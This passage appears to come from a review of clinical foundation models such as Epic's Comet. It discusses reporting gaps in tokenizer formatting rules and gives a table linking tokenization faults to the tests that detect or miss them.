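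The review covered work published up to October 2025 and found in two medical databases, so it leaves out the newest models and may have missed studies that appeared only as preprints or at computing conferences. In February 2026, Epic made the Curiosity-0226 models available to researchers at organisations that contribute to its database, but this access is for research, not routine clinical use.

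When a study leaves out formatting rules, another hospital has to guess them, which makes format faults more likely. Even detailed descriptions can conflict. Epic's two reports, for example, give different numbers for the procedures Comet covers. Publishing the tokenizer, its bin boundaries and a few synthetic records with their correct tokens would remove most of the guesswork. Studies could also report the share of events dropped, the unknown-token rate, the token limit and the share of simulations that finished.

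### Which tests catch which faults

Most entries in this table follow from the tokenizers' rules and have not been confirmed by experiment. Replay means testing against correct reference tokens, using records that contain the situation in question.

| Fault | Tests that should catch it | Tests that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Age and starting year swapped in Comet's header | replay; token counts by position | grammar check, if both values are valid; total token counts; perplexity |
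| Visit-end tokens missing | replay; token counts; completion rate for length-of-stay forecasts | grammar check, if visits may still be open |
| Creatinine in the wrong unit | replay; counts of each test's bins, by laboratory | grammar check; unknown-token rate; fingerprint of tokenizer files |
| Bins refitted to local patients | replay; fingerprint of tokenizer files | bin counts; grammar check |
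| Local codes without a mapping | count of source events against prompt events; results by event frequency | unknown-token rate, if the pipeline drops the events |
| Time tokens missing | replay; token counts; paired-format test | grammar check; average perplexity, which may even improve |
| Short time token added to the end of every prompt | replay; grammar check; calibration | AUROC; total token counts |
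| Diagnoses that arrive after the forecast | silent trial; shortcut audit | replay from completed records; accuracy on historical data |
| New model used with the old tokenizer | fingerprint of tokenizer files; replay; perplexity | validation loss from the developers' own records |
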